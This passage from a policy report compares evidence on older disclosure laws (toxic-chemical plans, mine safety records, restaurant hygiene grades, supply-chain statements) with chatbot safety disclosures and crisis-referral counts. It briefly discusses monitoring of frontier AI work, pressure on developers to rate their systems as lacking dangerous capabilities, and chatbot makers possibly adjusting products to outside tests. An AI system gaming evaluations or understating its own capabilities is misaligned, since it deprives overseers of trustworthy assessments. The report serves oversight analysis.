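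OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said the wider security program had caused major costs and delays. These costs and delays suggest that the company did more than change its wording, but they do not show that it fully followed the framework, because some Astra work continued under the new controls. OpenAI could say that it had specified the necessary standards by then, while a critic could argue that it should have stopped all development until it had.

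A rule with such serious consequences can also bias the decision about whether it applies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," according to Gallagher. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. But the pressure is a reason for someone outside the company to check a rating that allows a release, even when the company appears to have followed its policy.

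## What disclosure duties have done in other industries

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra after both a break-in and a finding under its own framework, so outsiders cannot tell how much the framework contributed to the slowdown. Older disclosure laws are easier to study because many covered some companies but not similar ones. Comparing the two groups shows a law's effect only if both would have changed in the same way without it.

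### Plans for reducing toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to plan how they would cut their use or release of toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those in the 14 states with those elsewhere. Plants subject to the planning requirement cut their total releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the difference between these plants and similar facilities at nearly 60,000 pounds.

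Coglianese wrote in The Regulatory Review's *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global* that states with planning laws had a 30% greater decline in certain kinds of toxic pollution, but that the reductions tapered off about six years after the laws passed. When he and Nash interviewed managers in Massachusetts, quite a few said that planning had become mostly paperwork once they had made the cheap and easy changes. A chatbot provider might likewise discover a hotline number that no longer works while writing its first crisis protocol, then reuse the same text every year.

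Some of the recorded decline in pollution may not have happened. Suppose a plant must report its releases only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds of a chemical. If it uses 10,100 pounds one year and 9,900 the next, and releases about 2,000 pounds each year, its reported releases fall from about 2,000 pounds to zero. Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* describes an analysis, from the same research project as Bennear's study, that estimated such thresholds could account for up to 40% of the decline recorded in Massachusetts. Rankings of plants by reported releases could also be wrong 45% of the time.

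Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, reduced this problem by studying only the nearly 6,500 plants that had to report every year from 1988 to 2003. They looked at a broader group of state programs, which offered technical help, grants and awards or penalized plants for not reporting. The programs cut a typical plant's yearly releases by 11% to 15%. Good ideas spread mainly within an industry, even between distant states, which supports the hope that chatbot companies will copy each other's safeguards. Penalties for not reporting changed releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

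Studies without a good comparison group can easily credit a program with improvements it didn't cause. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal program in 1998 and reported large environmental improvements, but Coglianese and Nash cite research by Jason Scott Johnston showing that many of those improvements came before the program began. Crediting SB 53 with a safeguard that a developer already had would be the same mistake.

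### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. Regulators had already been posting those records online for a decade, so the requirement only gave people another place to see them.

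Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. Relative to the other mines, citations for safety violations at the covered mines fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Covered coal mines also produced less per hour of work, which added labor costs of about 0.9% of revenue. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), makes the same comparison.

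The evidence is strong for a study of this kind. The two groups of mines followed similar trends from 2000 until the rule, and they responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that applied to every mine. These similarities make it less likely that public anger over the disaster, rather than the reports, explains the result.

Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company had to announce that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its shares fell by an average of 0.41%, or about $4 million for a company worth $1 billion. Mutual funds also sold some of their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. A privately owned companion app has no publicly traded shares, though its owners may still worry about the next round of funding.

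The reports also contained findings from outside inspectors, which chatbot policies mostly lack. Federal inspectors visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times, and a mine owner has to disclose any serious violations the inspectors find.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In late 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Within weeks, the county ordered restaurants to display a hygiene inspection grade. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores then rose by about 5%. They also found that a restaurant's revenue had no connection with its hygiene score before the grades were displayed, but that afterward an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

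Higher scores could have meant only that inspectors had become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence of growing leniency and cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego. Jin and Leslie's most important result was therefore a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited this result in 61% of the debates it identified over adopting grades elsewhere.

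Ho and colleagues attributed the fall in illness to the end of one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. The outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch, had struck the south of the state in the mid-1990s and was ending when grading began. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to southern counties that had not changed their grading policies, they found the same apparent effect.

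In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) showed that illness in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California. They acknowledged that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak is the better explanation because salmonella had been declining since the middle of the decade, before any restaurant posted a grade card.

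Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and there is other evidence that diners respond to scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a conference paper on San Francisco, found that posting scores on the review site Yelp reduced intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced intended purchases there by a further 9%, and restaurants that got a warning were less likely to get a second. The grades therefore probably changed where people ate and how restaurants behaved. It is uncertain whether they prevented much illness, and this weakens the best-known example of successful disclosure.

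### Statements about slavery in supply chains

A chatbot child safety policy has more in common with the statements required by California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act, because chatbot providers will also be describing their own efforts. Since 2012, the Act has required certain large companies to post what they are doing to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains.

Many companies didn't comply. KnowTheChain (2015), a group that campaigns against forced labor, looked at 500 companies it believed the law covered and found that only 31% had a statement meeting every requirement. The California State Auditor (2024) later found that 10% of the companies it selected complied. The two chose their companies differently, so the figures don't prove that compliance got worse, but both are very low for a duty companies can meet by posting a web page.

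Weak enforcement probably explains much of this. The state's tax board lists the covered companies each year using limited information from tax returns, and the list is probably inaccurate and incomplete. The attorney general can ask a court to order a company to comply, but according to the California State Auditor, his office has not actively checked compliance since 2016. Companion chatbots could be even harder to track, because SB 243 has no size threshold and a two-person company can release an app. Unlike the supply-chain law, SB 243 lets private individuals sue.

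The law may still have done some good. A study summarized by HKU Business School found that after it took effect, covered companies checked their suppliers more carefully and those suppliers' human rights performance improved. The effects were stronger where companies faced greater pressure. These findings are compatible with poor compliance overall, because companies that activists watch may do much more while obscure ones do nothing. Most small companion apps don't get the attention that ChatGPT and Character.AI already do.

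Companies can also respond by moving the problem to where it gets less scrutiny. *Migration of Global Supply Chains*, a conference paper on broader reporting duties in several countries, found that companies subject to these duties chose more new suppliers in places with weaker enforcement and less public information. A chatbot provider could do something similar by declaring its app adults-only while doing little to keep teenagers out.

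Social media companies' risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act are closer in subject to chatbot safety policies, but their effect is harder to isolate. The Act's strictest duties cover nearly all of the largest services, so researchers have almost no similar services without those duties to compare them with. Publication also began alongside audits, fines and investigations by a regulator, so if a platform became safer for teenagers, any of these could be the cause.

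### The cases compared

The older duties differ in four features that also vary among chatbot laws. The last two rows show the same features for documents that California will require in 2027.

| Duty | Results or intentions? | Standard format? | Does anyone inspect? | Can a reader act on it? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution-prevention plans | Intentions | Partly | Partly; quality is hard to judge | Rarely; Massachusetts keeps plans confidential | Releases fell faster for about six years |
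| Mine safety records | Results | Yes | Yes, several times a year | Yes, by selling shares | 13% fewer injuries |
| Restaurant grades | Results of inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes, by eating elsewhere | Higher scores; effect on illness doubtful |
| Supply-chain statements | Intentions and efforts | No | Hardly | Partly, mainly campaigners | Better checks on suppliers; poor compliance |
| Chatbot child safety policy | Intentions and design | No | Yes, but parents may not see the audit | Barely; policies are hard to compare | None yet |
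| Yearly count of crisis referrals | Activity of one safeguard | Partly; one number, but companies may count differently | Not routinely | Barely | None yet |

Mine records and restaurant grades have all four features, and both changed what companies did. But four older cases are too few to show which feature matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. Inspection may explain much of the effect. Coglianese and Nash describe a federal effort to clean up Boston's Charles River by setting goals and focusing managers' attention on them. Researchers who studied the effort concluded that the accompanying inspections and enforcement played a major role in its success.

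The pollution plans are the exception, since they did well with few of these features. Pressure from readers can't explain much of their effect, because Massachusetts kept its plans confidential. A chatbot child safety policy could likewise change what a company does even if no parent ever reads it. The benefit would then probably come in the first few years and depend on the company doing real work to write the policy, which it could avoid by keeping the text vague.

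Adding a test result would be the easiest way to improve a child safety policy's position in the table. If every provider had to post its score on the same set of simulated conversations, and the auditor California already requires had to confirm the score, the policy would have most of what made the mine records useful.

### Why a referral count is hard to interpret

A count of crisis referrals looks like a result, because it is a number about something that happened. But the number depends on four things at once:

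referrals = conversations × share with a real risk × share of those caught ÷ share of referrals that are correct

Suppose an app has 10 million conversations in a year, and one in 1,000 involves a real risk of suicide. Its detector catches 30% of those 10,000 conversations, or 3,000. If 75% of its referrals are correct, it makes 4,000 in total. The next year it reports 6,000. Any of these changes would explain the increase:

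| What changed | Real risks | Caught | Referrals | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| The app got 50% more conversations | 15,000 | 4,500 | 6,000 | 10,500 |
| The detector improved, catching 45% | 10,000 | 4,500 | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| False alarms grew to half of referrals | 10,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| More users became suicidal, perhaps because of the chatbot | 15,000 | 4,500 | 6,000 | 10,500 |

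The number of missed users fell in one case, stayed the same in another and rose by half in the other two. A reader who sees only the figures 4,000 and 6,000 cannot tell which of these happened. A fall in referrals is just as ambiguous.

Repeated referrals make referral counts even harder to compare. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, one model usually kept recommending help through ten refusals by the user, while another almost always stopped after the first. If every recommendation counts as a referral, an app built on the first model could report about ten times as many as an app built on the second, for the same number of equally distressed users.

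Christensen and colleagues had a similar problem with mine citations, because inspectors who spend longer in a mine find more violations, so they divided citations by hours of inspection. Colorado's draft rules would allow a similar adjustment for chatbots, dividing by the number of conversations, but California's reports would not. The number of missed cases would still be unknown, and checking a random sample of unflagged conversations might give only a rough estimate. If one in 1,000 conversations carries a real risk, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten at most, so the company would have to check far more or concentrate on conversations with some sign of distress.

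### Where the parallels fail

Mines and restaurant kitchens change slowly enough that last year's inspection helps predict this year's risk. A chatbot provider can replace its model overnight, so an annual report may describe a product that no longer exists. The timing of chatbot disclosures would have to depend more on model releases than on fixed dates, as it does for the transparency reports under SB 53.

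Chatbots also lack an agreed measure of harm. A broken leg in a mine is clearly an injury, and a laboratory can confirm salmonella. When a teenager who used a chatbot dies by suicide, families, companies and doctors may disagree about whether the chatbot contributed, and the same chatbot may have helped somebody else. Deaths are also too rare to show whether a law works. Even for food poisoning, Ho and colleagues had hoped to use hospital admissions to test restaurant grades in Seattle and surrounding King County, but admissions varied so much that even a 20% effect would have been hard to detect. Los Angeles County averaged 213 salmonella admissions a year, compared with 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases. Researchers evaluating chatbot laws will similarly need to measure something more common than deaths, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice in simulated conversations.

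Chatbot providers' motives also differ from manufacturers'. Coglianese and Nash explain that planning works partly by getting managers to look for changes that help both the environment and profits. For example, a factory that uses less solvent spends less on it. A companion app that interrupts a lonely user's six-hour conversation may lose usage, so its managers have less reason to make the changes their planning identifies. On the other hand, each new model brings new faults, some cheap to fix, so the benefits of planning might last longer than they did in factories.

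Chatbots are easier for outsiders to check than mines, because customers can't inspect a mine's roof but outsiders can test a chatbot themselves. They lose this advantage if the company blocks their accounts or adjusts the product to their tests.

The parallels are weaker still for catastrophic risk from frontier models. The studies of mines, kitchens and factories all measured harms that occur every year, while a developer's framework concerns an event that may never happen. Rules on chemical accidents are a better match because they require facilities to plan against rare disasters, but evidence on them is limited. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* concluded that claims for and against different types of safety regulation were "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research on which types work, and where, was lacking.
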